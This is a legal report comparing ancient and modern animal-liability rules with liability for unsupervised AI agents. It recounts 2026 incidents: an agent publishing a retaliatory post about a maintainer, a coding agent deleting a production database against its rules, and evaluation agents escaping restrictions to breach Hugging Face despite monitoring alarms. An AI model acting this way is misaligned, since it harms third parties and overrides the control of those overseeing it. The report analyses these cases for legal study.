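# Liability when an agent acts while its principal cannot supervise: animals, entrusted things and AI agents

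## The problem, the legal terms and a test case

Tort law is the part of private law under which a person who has suffered harm can make someone else pay for it. In most tort cases the defendant did the harm personally, such as by driving through a red light or throwing a punch. A smaller and much older group of cases concerns harm done by something in the defendant's charge, or by someone acting on the defendant's behalf, when the defendant was in no position to stop it. For example, an ox gores a neighbour's cow while the ox's owner is travelling, a horse bolts from the kerb where the carter left it, or a friend borrows a car and hits a pedestrian. Neither the owner nor the victim did anything at the moment of the harm, and legal systems have disagreed for a few thousand years about who should bear the loss.

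AI agents have made these cases relevant again. An AI agent is an AI system that acts in the world toward a goal, for example by sending messages, editing files, making purchases or switching equipment on and off. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) compares ordinary language models to copilots that produce content on request, and AI agents to autopilots. The person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts is its principal. A principal who hands work to an AI agent usually intends to do something else while it runs. The question is who pays when the agent does harm and its principal could not have intervened.

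### Four reasons a principal cannot intervene

The simplest reason a principal cannot supervise her agent is absence. She is on a long flight or asleep, and would act if she knew what the agent was doing. Absence is usually foreseeable, so she can prepare for it by finding a stand-in or switching the agent off.

Incapacity is different because even an urgent message would not help. A principal in a coma cannot respond, and strokes and car crashes seldom leave time to make arrangements beforehand.

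If the principal dies, supervision never resumes. A human agent's authority generally ends at that point, but software will keep running for as long as the account behind it stays open. Any claim the victim has is against the dead person's estate, and the victim would have the difficult task of explaining why the estate owes money for something that happened after the death.

A principal who is awake and watching the screen may also be unable to keep up, because the agent is too fast or there are too many agents. Kolt doubts that monitoring, one of the usual remedies for an unreliable human agent, will work well on systems that operate at such speed and scale. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a case where one person assigns a task, the agent spreads it over thousands of subagents, and no human can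 easily reconstruct afterwards who did what.

This inability to supervise lasts as long as the agent runs, and the principal knows about it from the start. Unlike a principal who falls into a coma, a firm that launches thousands of subagents has chosen to be unable to watch them. That choice seems to be a reason to hold the firm liable, but not a conclusive one. An agent that a human could follow step by step would save its principal very little work, so a rule that treated every use of an unwatched agent as careless would come close to banning agents.

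### The legal terms

Damages are the money a court orders the defendant to pay to compensate for the victim's loss. If a neighbour backs into a parked scooter and the repair costs $400, the damages are $400. Victims sometimes get less than the whole sum because they were partly to blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a victim who bears 1% of the fault for a $100,000 loss. The victim recovers $99,000 under comparative negligence but nothing under the older rule of contributory negligence.

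Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. Suppose a shopkeeper mops the floor, puts out no sign, and a customer slips and breaks her wrist. In American law, she generally must show five things: that the shopkeeper owed her a duty of care, that he breached it, that the breach caused her fall, that the breach and the fall were closely enough connected, and that she suffered damage. Nguyen and colleagues gave their study's participants a working version of the middle three: whether the defendant lacked care, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether it was foreseeable.

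Strict liability is liability for harm regardless of how much care was taken. If a demolition firm follows every precaution when using explosives and a rock still goes through someone's roof, the firm must pay for the damage.

Vicarious liability is liability for another's wrong because of one's relationship to the wrongdoer. If a pizza company's driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist during a delivery, the company must pay even if it hired, trained and supervised the driver properly. Vicarious liability requires a wrong by the driver, however, which causes problems when the "driver" is software.

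It is unsettled which of these governs AI agents. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says that courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and there is not yet full agreement on what reasonable practice is.

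### Two kinds of agent, and three parties behind one of them

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which Kolt quotes, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another shall act on his behalf and subject to his control, and the other consents. An estate agent and a company's purchasing manager both fit this definition. An AI agent does not, because it is not a person in law and has no legal capacity to consent. Kolt still finds agency law useful because AI agents raise many of the same questions, such as what the agent may do without asking and what it must report. But the liability rules of agency law can't simply be applied to AI agents.

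It also follows that an AI agent cannot be a defendant, which affects how people assign blame. Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 American participants, acting as mock jurors, short stories of harm involving generative AI, and 36% of them put some of the fault on the AI system itself. When the researchers explained that the system could not bear fault and asked for a fresh allocation, some of that blame went to the user or the victim rather than to the company that had deployed the system. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted. Even at the low end, victims can lose money because jurors first assigned part of the blame to a system that cannot pay.

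The developer of an AI agent builds the system, the deployer puts it into service, and the user gives it a task. Sometimes one firm fills all three roles, but more often the parties are unrelated, and a cloud host may be a fourth. Axios reports that a man in Australia asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking system and removed someone else. The man presumably did not want a break-in. Legislatures have begun to write rules on whether the user, the deployer or the developer should be liable to the person who lost the place.

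The division matters most when one of the parties has no money. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect everything owed from any one defendant who was partly at fault. In the $100,000 example, a rich developer with 1% of the fault could have to pay $99,000 because a user with 98% cannot pay.

### Three incidents from 2026

In February an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain the library, saw that the proposal came from an AI and closed it. Willison (2026) noted that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh's supposed prejudice. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reports that the post drew on research into his background and cast him as a gatekeeper who felt threatened. If the post's false claims damaged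 his reputation, the tort is defamation.

The person in charge was an anonymous operator, who came forward some days later and described the project as a social experiment. Shambaugh published the operator's statement on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator says that he did not tell the agent to attack anyone and did not read the post before it went up. That is easy to believe, because he usually replied "you respond, dont ask me" when the agent told him about comments on its work. The post appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity by the agent. After hearing about the bad reaction, he told the agent to be more professional but left it running, and it was still active six days after the post.

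So the operator was absent by choice. He had no chance to stop a post he had not seen, but he had plenty of chance to take it down afterwards. He also may not have been absent at all. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that no agent existed and a human wrote the post. If the operator directed it, this is an ordinary case of deliberate wrongdoing. The loss is hard to value in money. Shambaugh spent hours on a public reply, which he thinks has protected his reputation for now. For days he had no idea whom to hold responsible, and he still does not know the operator's name.

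PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, lost its production database, which held its customers' live bookings, on a Friday in April. Its founder, Crane, describes the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine job in a test environment. The agent ran into a problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which took nine seconds. The volume held the live data and the backups stored with it. Nobody had asked for a deletion. Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company, Railway, agrees in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent had not been told to delete a database.

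Crane was not away or ill. He had written rules forbidding the agent to take destructive actions that nobody had requested, and he says he did not know that access his company had set up for a minor purpose extended to its production data. He also lists several earlier episodes in which the same tool had destroyed users' work, one of which a Cursor employee publicly acknowledged in December 2025. He offers these as evidence against the vendor, but a rental firm suing PocketOS could use them to argue that PocketOS had reason to be wary.

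The loss fell on both PocketOS and its customers, who had people arriving on Saturday morning to collect cars and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment records and emails. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) put the outage at more than 30 hours. Crane said that Railway's chief executive had the data restored within 30 minutes of hearing about the deletion, as 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reported. The remaining loss is a weekend of disruption, which would support a much smaller claim than the one Crane feared when he wrote his post. PocketOS is in an odd legal position because it was both the agent's principal and its first victim.

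In the largest of the three incidents, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous agent system run by unknown people and said that the company had reported it to the police. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one that it never meant to release, with some of their usual safeguards deliberately switched off. OpenAI was developer, deployer and user at once, so this case does not raise the usual question of who was in charge.

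What it knew, and when, is more complicated. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of internet access that the rules forbade |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; staff trace it to agents in a hacking evaluation and advise that the run need not stop |
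| 5–7 July | Staff find that agents have compromised an internal service, take it offline, add restrictions, and resume the evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion has affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm leads OpenAI to the evaluation, and then to evidence linking its agents to the intrusion |

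OpenAI took a week after the intrusion ended to recognise its own agents in it, and partway through that week it was asking Hugging Face, the victim, whether OpenAI might be a victim too. The volume of activity explains much of this. Hugging Face's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events, and the company needed its own AI to make sense of them.

But "could not have intervened" is a generous description of OpenAI's position. On 27 June a person who could have stopped the run advised against stopping it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) more bluntly describes them as warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI's best reply is probably that most of the warnings concerned mischief inside its own network, and that nobody inferred from them an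 attack on another company.

Hugging Face lost control of credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories, and had to rebuild machines, replace its secrets and hire outside investigators. Its disclosure did not put a figure on these losses. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. His statement counts against deliberate harm but leaves open whether OpenAI was negligent. Alabama's attorney general has since sent OpenAI a subpoena.

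### The landlord case

In all three incidents the principal was alive and conscious. The old rules often dealt with owners who were dead or unconscious, and comparing the rules requires a fixed set of facts, so this report uses an invented case.

Mara owns a small building and lets an AI agent run its heating and bookings. An accident that was not her fault leaves her unconscious for nine days, and nobody else is supervising the agent. On day three the agent opens a valve and floods a tenant's flat, at a cost of $30,000. On day five it deletes the booking records of a neighbouring firm, which loses $40,000. Neither the tenant nor the firm was careless. Mara is the agent's user, one company deployed it, and another developed the model. In a variant, the agent had wrongly opened a valve a month before the accident, and Mara knew.

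The three basic forms of liability give different results. Under strict liability, if it applied to her, Mara would owe $70,000 despite her coma. Vicarious liability requires a wrongdoer other than Mara, and the agent cannot legally be one. In negligence, nothing she did on day three or day five can count against her, so the tenant and the firm would have to show that she was careless before the accident, for example by giving the agent control of the valve with no automatic limit on the flow.

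They would also have to show that the carelessness made a difference. Suppose the flood took ten minutes, at four in the morning. A healthy Mara would have slept through it, so her coma made no difference. The same is true of the deleted records if the deletion took seconds, as it did at PocketOS. Her incapacity matters much more if the water ran for two days, because a conscious landlord would have spoken to the tenant by phone within the hour.

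The variant gives the tenant a far better claim, because Mara had seen the agent make exactly this mistake and left it in control of the valve. It may not help the neighbouring firm. A wrongly opened valve is evidence that the agent is unreliable with valves, but whether it is also evidence that the agent might delete somebody's records depends on how general a warning has to be. OpenAI's alarms in May and June raise the same difficulty.

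## The owner answers once warned: goring oxen, dogs and owners who were away

One of the oldest families of tort rules depends on the difference between Mara's case and its variant. An animal's owner pays little or nothing for the first harm it does, but pays in full once he knows its habits.

### The innocuous ox and the forewarned ox

The rule appears in Exodus 21:28–36. If an ox kills a person, the ox is stoned and its owner goes free. But if the ox had a habit of goring, and its owner had been warned but did not keep it in, he faces death too, unless he pays a ransom for his life. If an ox kills someone else's ox, the two owners sell the live ox and split the price and the carcass. If the ox was known to gore, its owner must replace the dead animal and gets the carcass.

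The rabbis whose rulings make up the Mishnah, a law code from about 200 CE, turned these verses into a scale of damages. The owner of an innocuous ox, meaning one without a proven habit of goring, pays half the damage, and the owner of a forewarned ox pays all of it. Rabbi Shimon ben Elazar applied the same scale to an ox that pushes, bites, kicks or lies down on things and breaks them (translated on Sefaria). The half payment comes only from the sale of the ox that gored, so its owner can't lose more than the ox. The full payment comes from the best property in the owner's estate.

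Suppose an ox worth 60 kills an ox worth 200, and the carcass is worthless. If the goring ox was innocuous, the victim can claim half the loss, 100, but he can collect only from the ox, so he gets 60 and bears the other 140. If it was forewarned, its owner must pay the full 200, more than three times what the ox was worth. Literally splitting the live ox's price, as in Exodus, would give the victim only 30. The half-damage rule gives the same result when the two oxen are worth the same, and a more sensible one when they are not. If an ox worth 600 killed a calf worth 20, for example, splitting the price would give the calf's owner 300.

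An ox became forewarned only after it had gored three times and the person in charge of it had been warned in court, as a discussion of borrowed oxen on Sefaria explains. Full payment therefore began with the fourth goring. Even then, under another rule in the same chapter of the Mishnah, an ox forewarned for goring its own kind was still innocuous toward other species, and one that gored only on the Sabbath was still innocuous on weekdays.

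Even the owner of a forewarned ox could escape liability by guarding it properly. The rabbis assume this in the Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Kamma Daf 39b*, a modern translation of one page of the Talmud, which consists of the Mishnah and later rabbis' debates about it. They argued about owners who guarded the animal badly. Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, explained one ruling of half damages by saying that some guarding, even if inadequate, excused the owner from the extra half that came with the warning but not from the original half.

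### When the owner cannot hear the warning

This scheme needs an owner who can stand in court and hear witnesses. The *Babylonian Talmud* (Bava Kamma 39a–b) discusses owners who cannot.

The Mishnah there begins by exempting an owner who is a deaf-mute, an insane person or a minor. Such an owner pays nothing if his ox gores a competent person's ox, but a competent owner must pay if his ox gores one of theirs. The rabbis grouped these people together because they regarded them all as unable to bear legal obligations.

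The next clause seems to contradict the exemption, because under it the court appoints a steward once such an ox has gored. Rava reconciled the two by saying that the court does nothing about an ordinary ox but appoints a steward when the animals have a reputation for goring. Witnesses then testify before the steward, which makes the ox forewarned. If it gores again, full payment is due from the best of the estate. Nobody pays for the earlier gorings.

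Medieval commentators disagreed about why the court waits. According to *Bava Kamma 39a-b* (2016), a short guide to the passage, Rashi's reason was procedural: courts did not collect from orphans' movable goods, and half damages come out of the ox, which is movable. Ra'avad thought that orphans needed the ox for field work and that losing it would hurt them too much. The Tosafists' reason matters most for AI agents. They argued that the owner of an innocuous ox pays only half because he could not have known it might attack, and that people who cannot look after their property at all deserve that leniency even more.

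The steward's main job, then, is to receive the warning. The translation in *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 4 Mishnah 4* explains that he counts as the owner under the verse in Exodus that requires that the owner be warned.

Two rabbis of the third century disagreed about who should pay when the forewarned ox gored again. Rabbi Yohanan said that the money should come from the orphans' estate, because nobody would agree to serve as a steward if stewards had to pay. Rabbi Yose bar Hanina said that the steward should pay and recover the money from the orphans when they grew up. Rabbi Yohanan's view seemed to conflict with his ruling elsewhere that courts should leave orphans' property alone unless an interest-bearing debt or a widow's claim was draining it. The discussion rejects the idea of swapping the two names, because Rabbi Yose bar Hanina was a judge and unlikely to have held a mistaken view.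 Instead, it treats damage to others as an exception to the rule. According to a note in the translation, this is probably because public safety suffers if victims must wait for children to come of age.

Under both views the victim is paid immediately. They differ on whether the orphans pay from what they own now or the steward advances the money, at the risk that the orphans will never be able to repay him. A later ruling, as translated on Sefaria, requires stewards to pay for the damage from their own best property but excuses them from the ransom if the ox kills a person. The rabbis explained that ransom is a form of atonement, which orphaned children do not need.

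The next case is an owner who had been competent but lost his faculties, or who had gone overseas. The second-century rabbi Sumakhos held that the ox stays innocuous until witnesses testify before the owner himself. The majority, called the Sages in the text, wanted a steward here too. Taken literally, Sumakhos's rule would let an ox gore without limit while its owner was abroad. The later rabbis doubted that he meant this, because he also said that the ox "reverts" to being innocuous when the owner comes home, which it could do only if it had become forewarned in the meantime. They concluded that he objected only to taking half damages out of an innocuous ox while its owner was away. On that reading, the Sages were more generous to victims than the Mishnah is in Rava's version, since their steward could also pay for an innocuous ox.

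The rabbis treated the traveller the same as the man who went mad, even though the traveller could have left someone in charge and they could have made him pay for failing to. They seem to have cared only about whether the warning could reach anyone.

The rabbis also disagreed about what happens when the owner recovers, grows up or comes back. Rabbi Meir and Sumakhos held that the ox becomes innocuous again. Rabbi Yose (not the later Rabbi Yose bar Hanina) held that it stays forewarned. The Talmud traces the dispute to whether a change of custody changes the animal's status. The rule for borrowed oxen supports Rabbi Meir, since if an ox became forewarned while a borrower had it and gored again after going home, its owner paid only half the damages. Rabbi Yose treats the warning as a finding about the ox, while Rabbi Meir treats it more like a message that binds only the person who received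 it.

### The scienter rule and the dog-bite statutes

The common law of England and America had a similar rule for tame animals, called the scienter rule, from the Latin for "knowingly". In the Washington State Court of Appeals' *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015), Chief Judge Siddoway restated it as the state's courts had applied it for more than a century. The keeper of a domestic animal must take ordinary care to stop it hurting people. If he knows it is vicious, he must pay for the injuries it causes, however carefully he kept it. This is harsher than the rabbinic rule, under which good guarding still protected a forewarned owner. The scienter rule also takes effect sooner, since it requires no court hearing and no count of three.

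The case concerned a ram that Rodney MacHugh kept on the land of his friend Jay Rhodes. MacHugh, who had bred sheep for over thirty years, had chosen it as the friendliest of three that the seller had raised on a bottle. For a month it let Rhodes pet it. In August 2012, after MacHugh had put ewes in with it, the ram knocked Rhodes down as he was turning on his sprinklers and kept butting him for up to half an hour, until a neighbour distracted it. Rhodes, who was 82, suffered a concussion, five broken ribs and a broken sternum and shoulder. He refused to accuse his friend of negligence. Instead, he asked the court to hold all ram owners strictly liable, arguing that everyone knows rams are dangerous.

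The court refused. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law, strict liability requires a dangerous tendency that is abnormal for the animal's class, and butting people is normal for rams. The court added, as a matter of policy, that the temper that makes rams, bulls and stallions dangerous goes with their usefulness for breeding, so society accepts the risk. A ram's owner must take more care than a ewe's, but he is liable only if he fails to take it. Rhodes relied without success on a suggestion in the newer *Restatement (Third)* that courts might one day treat especially dangerous breeds or sexes differently.

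People often call the scienter rule the one-bite rule, which is slightly misleading because an owner can know that a dog is dangerous before it bites anyone. The commentary in the Illinois Courts' *Animals* (2003), a set of model jury instructions, cites a 1936 case about a woman who bought a dog to watch her property and chained it up in the daytime. The court held that her precautions showed she knew it would probably bite. The owner is strictly liable only for harm that comes from the tendency he knew about. If he knows that his dog bites and it knocks over a cyclist, the strict rule doesn't cover the cyclist's injuries.

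Many legislatures have made owners liable even for a dog's first bite. About 36 American states have strict liability laws for dog bites, according to Wisch and Conley (2025), in *Table of Dog Bite Strict Liability Statutes*. The Illinois statute, which has covered other animals besides dogs since 1973, requires the victim to show that the defendant's animal injured him, that he did not provoke it, that he was behaving peaceably, and that he had a right to be where he was. He does not have to show that the owner knew the animal was dangerous. Some statutes are narrower. For example, according to Justia's *Dog Bite Law*, strict liability covers only medical costs in Pennsylvania and excludes bites on the owner's own property in Maine. Victims who fall outside these statutes often still have to prove that the owner knew the animal was dangerous.

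### England's Animals Act and the frightened horse

Parliament replaced the scienter rule in England and Wales with the *Animals Act 1971*. For a tiger or another dangerous species, the keeper's knowledge makes no difference. For all other animals, section 2(2) sets three conditions for liability. The damage must be of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal did cause it. That likelihood must come from characteristics that are not normal in the species, or are normal only "at particular times or in particular circumstances". The keeper must also have known of those characteristics. The knowledge of an employee in charge of the animal counts as the keeper's, so an owner who is away can still count as warned.

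The leading case on section 2(2) is *Mirvahedy v Henley*, which the House of Lords decided in 2003. Shortly after midnight one night in August 1996, Hossein Mirvahedy was driving home from the Devon hotel he managed when a horse crashed into his car and seriously injured him. The horse was one of three that Andrew and Susan Henley kept in a nearby field. Something had terrified the horses, and nobody found out what. They knocked down an electric fence and a wooden one and bolted about a mile to the main road. Mirvahedy argued that the Henleys had fenced the field badly, and lost on that point. He also argued that they owed him damages under section 2(2) even if the fencing was good.

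The difficulty was that a terrified horse normally bolts. Lord Nicholls thought it would be reasonable to make someone who chooses to keep an animal he knows to be dangerous in some circumstances bear the risk, but also reasonable to expect the public to accept the ordinary behaviour of ordinary animals as part of the give and take of life. He thought this choice belonged to Parliament and the judges' job was to interpret its words. The Lords decided for Mirvahedy by three votes to two (Mulheron 2016, *Liability for Animals*). Bolting is normal in horses only when something has badly frightened them, so it is a characteristic that appears in particular circumstances.

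The trial judge had objected that all circumstances are particular, so this reading would cover almost everything. According to the High Court of Justice in *Sofia Schoultz v Vicki Ball & Ors* (2022), Lord Nicholls accepted that it covered most dangerous behaviour but gave an example of what it excluded. If a cow stumbles and falls on someone, the injury will probably be severe, but the danger comes from the cow's weight, and cows are always heavy. In *Schoultz* itself, a loose mare had landed on the roof of a taxi on a main road and caused a passenger a severe brain injury. The judge rejected the suggestion by the passenger's lawyer that "any level of fear" in the horse would be enough for liability.

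The knowledge condition proved easy to satisfy, because the keeper need only know that the species behaves this way in such circumstances. Oxford University Press' *Animals*, a textbook chapter, describes a case in which the Court of Appeal held a keeper liable for a horse that reared, though it had no record of doing so. A cattle owner escaped liability for a cow upset by separation from its calf, because there was no evidence that cows in general become so agitated. So an English horse owner who knows that horses can bolt and rear is in effect forewarned, without being told anything about his own horse.

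The section is still hard to apply. In the High Court of Justice's *Hazel Boyd v Debbie Hughes* (2025), a stable hand fell from a cantering young racehorse that had moved sharply to one side. Experts on both sides agreed that all horses do this occasionally, but the parties disagreed about whether it was a characteristic of "particular circumstances", since nobody knew why the horse had moved. Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 256* (2025) reported that the stable hand lost. Mulheron records that the government consulted in 2009 on changing the Act and that the consultation led to no change.

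### The case for a warning rule for AI agents

This approach is attractive for AI agents because it puts liability on someone who has been warned of a problem and can act on it. A principal who learns that his agent deletes files can switch it off, remove its access or insure against further deletions. If he carries on as before, it is hard to see why anyone else should pay. A court would also have less to decide than in a negligence case, because there is often a record of when a complaint reached the principal. Before any warning, half damages would split the loss between two people who could not have foreseen it, without discouraging people from using useful software.

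Under such a rule, the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh would owe little for the post, which the operator says he had not read, but he would owe the full cost of any similar post made after he heard about the reaction. His habit of telling the agent not to ask him shows a problem with the rule, because if only actual knowledge counts, a principal can reduce his liability by reading nothing. The rabbinic rule avoids this problem because the court warns the owner in person. The *Restatement (Third)* avoids it by holding an owner liable if he had reason to know of the danger.

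An unconscious principal cannot receive a warning, and if nobody can receive it for her, her agent will still count as innocuous after its tenth accident. The steward solves this by receiving warnings on her behalf. For AI agents, it would be better to name the steward in advance than to wait for a court to appoint one, since an agent can do a great deal of harm before a judge reads the application. The law could require anyone who sets up an agent that runs unattended to register a second person who can receive complaints and shut it down.

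Rabbi Yohanan's worry applies to the substitute too, since few friends or colleagues would take the job if they had to pay for the agent's next mistake. So an unpaid substitute should probably not be liable unless he ignores a warning, and the principal's money should cover the loss. Rabbi Yose bar Hanina's arrangement suits a professional better. A company that acted as substitute for a fee could pay victims at once, while the principal's accounts were out of reach, and collect from her when she recovered.

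The most serious weakness concerns the first accident. An ox does roughly the same damage each time it gores, so it makes some sense to treat the first goring as a warning to the owner. An AI agent's first serious mistake may be its worst, as it was for PocketOS. The states that passed dog-bite statutes made owners liable even for a first bite, though the risk was much smaller.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, proposes adapting the 1971 Act to AI agents. The paper is mainly about agents that commit crimes, including by hiring people who do not know what they are part of. Under the proposal, the user would be the agent's keeper and would be strictly liable if he knew that the agent was of a dangerous kind, for example because it had known criminal features, lacked safeguards, or ran on an open-source model that had not been through proper adversarial testing. Krook doubts that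 this would cover every case, because an agent may never have misbehaved before, and if misalignment is "random and sporadic" a user could hardly know that his own agent was dangerous. He adds that in many cases users may well know.

How serious the doubt is depends on which part of the Act one copies, and Krook conflates two parts. The keeper's knowledge matters only for ordinary animals. If Parliament classed some agents as a dangerous species, their keepers would be liable for the first accident whatever they knew, and the doubt would disappear. If agents are more like horses, *Mirvahedy* and the cases after it remove much of the doubt, because it is enough for the keeper to know how that kind of animal behaves. A user who knows that coding agents sometimes delete things when they run into an obstacle would then have the required knowledge, even if his own agent has never done so.

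But truly random misbehaviour would be a problem even then, because it would not be tied to particular circumstances. A small, constant chance of going wrong that every agent shares looks more like the cow's weight than the horse's panic. An American court following *Rhodes* would reach the same result for a different reason, since a fault that all agents share is not abnormal for the class. The warning rules therefore work best for agents with recognisable bad habits. It is also unclear whether a report about one copy of a model counts as a warning about the others, a question that did not arise with oxen.

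### Mara's flood and the deleted records

The old rules give Mara's victims very different amounts, depending on which one a court borrows.

| Rule | No earlier error | Mara knew of one wrongly opened valve |
|---|---|---|
| The Mishnah, as Rava explained it | Nothing to the tenant or the firm | Nothing, since one error is fewer than three |
| Scienter rule | Nothing, unless Mara was negligent | $30,000 to the tenant; nothing to the firm unless Mara was negligent |
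| Section 2(2), read as in *Mirvahedy* | Up to $70,000, if Mara knew that agents of this kind do such things in such circumstances | The same, but the tenant's claim is easier to prove |

If a court followed the Sages and let a steward pay half damages for an innocuous agent, the tenant would have a claim for $15,000 and the firm for $20,000. Both claims would be paid only from the value of the agent itself, and a software subscription is unlikely to sell for much. The firm also does badly in the variant, because the scienter rule and the Mishnah both impose full liability only for a habit the owner knew about, and Mara knew only about the valve.

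A named substitute would help the firm far more than any of these rules. On day three, with water coming through the ceiling, the tenant would call the number on the registration. The substitute would presumably switch the agent off, so it could not delete the firm's records on day five and cause the $40,000 loss. If the substitute left it running and it opened another valve, Mara's estate would pay for that flood in full because it came after a warning.

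The dispute about whether a warning lapses would matter once Mara woke up. On Rabbi Yose's view, the agent would still count as forewarned, so she would pay in full for the next flood even if nobody had told her about the last one. On Rabbi Meir's view, the agent would count as innocuous again, which is fair to Mara but not to a tenant who has already had one flood. Most of the disagreement would go away if the substitute had to tell her everything before handing the agent back.

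## The keeper answers whatever care was taken: wild animals and straying livestock

Some rules make the owner of an ox or a dog liable only after a warning, because most oxen and dogs do no harm. The common law never required a warning for a tiger. Its keeper had to pay for the first bite, whatever he knew about the tiger, however strong the cage was and wherever he was when it got out. No other rule is as harsh on an unconscious principal, but it is easy to apply because a court need not work out what she could have heard or done.

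### A monkey, two elephants and a camel

In *May v Burdett* (1846), a monkey bit someone and the victim won at trial. The keeper objected that the claim had not accused him of carelessness. Lord Denman answered that it did not have to, because the basis of the claim was "the keeping the animal after knowledge of its mischievous propensities". An American court repeated that phrase in *Popplewell v. Pierce* (1852).

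Although that formula mentions knowledge, it differs from the scienter rule because, for some species, the victim does not have to prove what the keeper knew. In *Applebee v Percy* (1874), Mr Justice Brett explained that a tiger's owner is liable without that proof. The scienter rule applies only to classes of animal that are not usually ferocious.

Courts classify an animal as wild or domestic by its species, regardless of the particular animal's temper. In *Filburn v People's Palace* (1890), an elephant exhibited to the public attacked a man, and the court ruled that anyone who keeps such an animal does so at his own peril. In *McQuaker v Goddard* (1940), a camel badly injured a man's hand, but the court classed camels as domestic animals and he lost.

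The hardest case for this method is *Behrens and Another v. Bertram Mills Circus Ltd*, decided by the Queen's Bench Division in 1957. Mrs Behrens and her husband worked in a booth at the circus's funfair, and the circus's trained Burmese elephants walked past it. The circus forbade dogs. According to Quimbee's short case brief, *Behrens v. Bertram Mills Circus, Ltd*, her manager brought his dog anyway, the dog barked at one of the elephants, and the elephant chased the dog, knocked down the booth and injured Mrs Behrens.

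Mr Justice Devlin accepted that this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow and had reacted to a small dog much as a cow would. He still held the circus liable, because the law treats an elephant as a wild animal however well trained it is. The circus was liable even though the person who caused the trouble had broken its rules.

### Why absence is no defence

Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 461. Strict Liability for Injury Caused by Wild Animal* (2024), a model jury instruction, a victim has to prove only that the defendant owned, kept or controlled the animal, that the victim was harmed, and that the animal was a substantial factor in causing the harm. Keepers are responsible "no matter how carefully they guard or restrain their animals". The commentary cites a 1955 California case in which the court said that the complaint is about keeping the animal at all, and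 that how it is kept is irrelevant.

That is why the keeper is liable even if he was asleep or abroad. His absence would answer a claim that he should have stopped the harm as it happened, but he is liable because he decided to keep a tiger. The idea goes back at least to the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale, whom a Missouri court quoted in 1857. In Hale's words, as vLex's *Section 12.54 Strict Liability* (2016) reprints them, an owner pays for the harm "though he uses his diligence to keep them up". Death may be the only absence that matters, because a dead man no longer keeps the tiger and the victim would have to find out who had taken it over.

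Under section 510 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the keeper also stays liable when the harm would not have happened without the unexpected act of another animal, a force of nature, or a third person who behaved innocently, carelessly or recklessly. The rule would cover the acts of both the dog in *Behrens* and the man who brought it. Section 522 sets a similar rule for dangerous activities such as blasting, and vLex's *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016) notes that the American Law Institute declined to take a position there on third persons who act intentionally.

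A car crash that knocks an AI agent's principal unconscious is the sort of unexpected event that does not relieve a keeper of liability. The case of a hacker who deliberately takes over someone's agent and uses it to harm a stranger falls within the question the Institute left open, at least for dangerous activities.

### Cattle that get through the fence

Farmers have long faced a similar rule for straying livestock. In *Byram v. Main* (1987), Chief Justice McKusick of the Supreme Judicial Court of Maine explained that the rule arose historically because courts identified the owner with his animal and treated its trespass as his own. Under section 504 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an owner is liable even if he took the utmost care to keep his livestock in.

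*Strict Liability*, a set of course materials from Lewis & Clark Law School, reproduces the *Restatement (Third)*'s sections on both kinds of animal. Section 21 makes anyone who owns or possesses livestock, or any other animal except a dog or cat, strictly liable for physical harm it does by intruding on someone else's land. Section 22 makes the owner or possessor of a wild animal strictly liable for physical harm it does anywhere. It defines a wild animal as one from a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained.

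An owner whose cattle stray onto someone else's land is liable for more than the grass they eat. *Troth v. Wills* (1898) gives the example of cattle that break the glass over a hotbed to reach the plants underneath. Cattle don't habitually break glass, but the owner must pay for it because they broke it to get at the food. The owner must also pay if an animal hurts someone who was lawfully trying to keep it out.

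American cattle owners seem to think this is fair. Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, quotes a comment in the newer *Restatement* reporting that they accept such liability in practice even where the law does not impose it.

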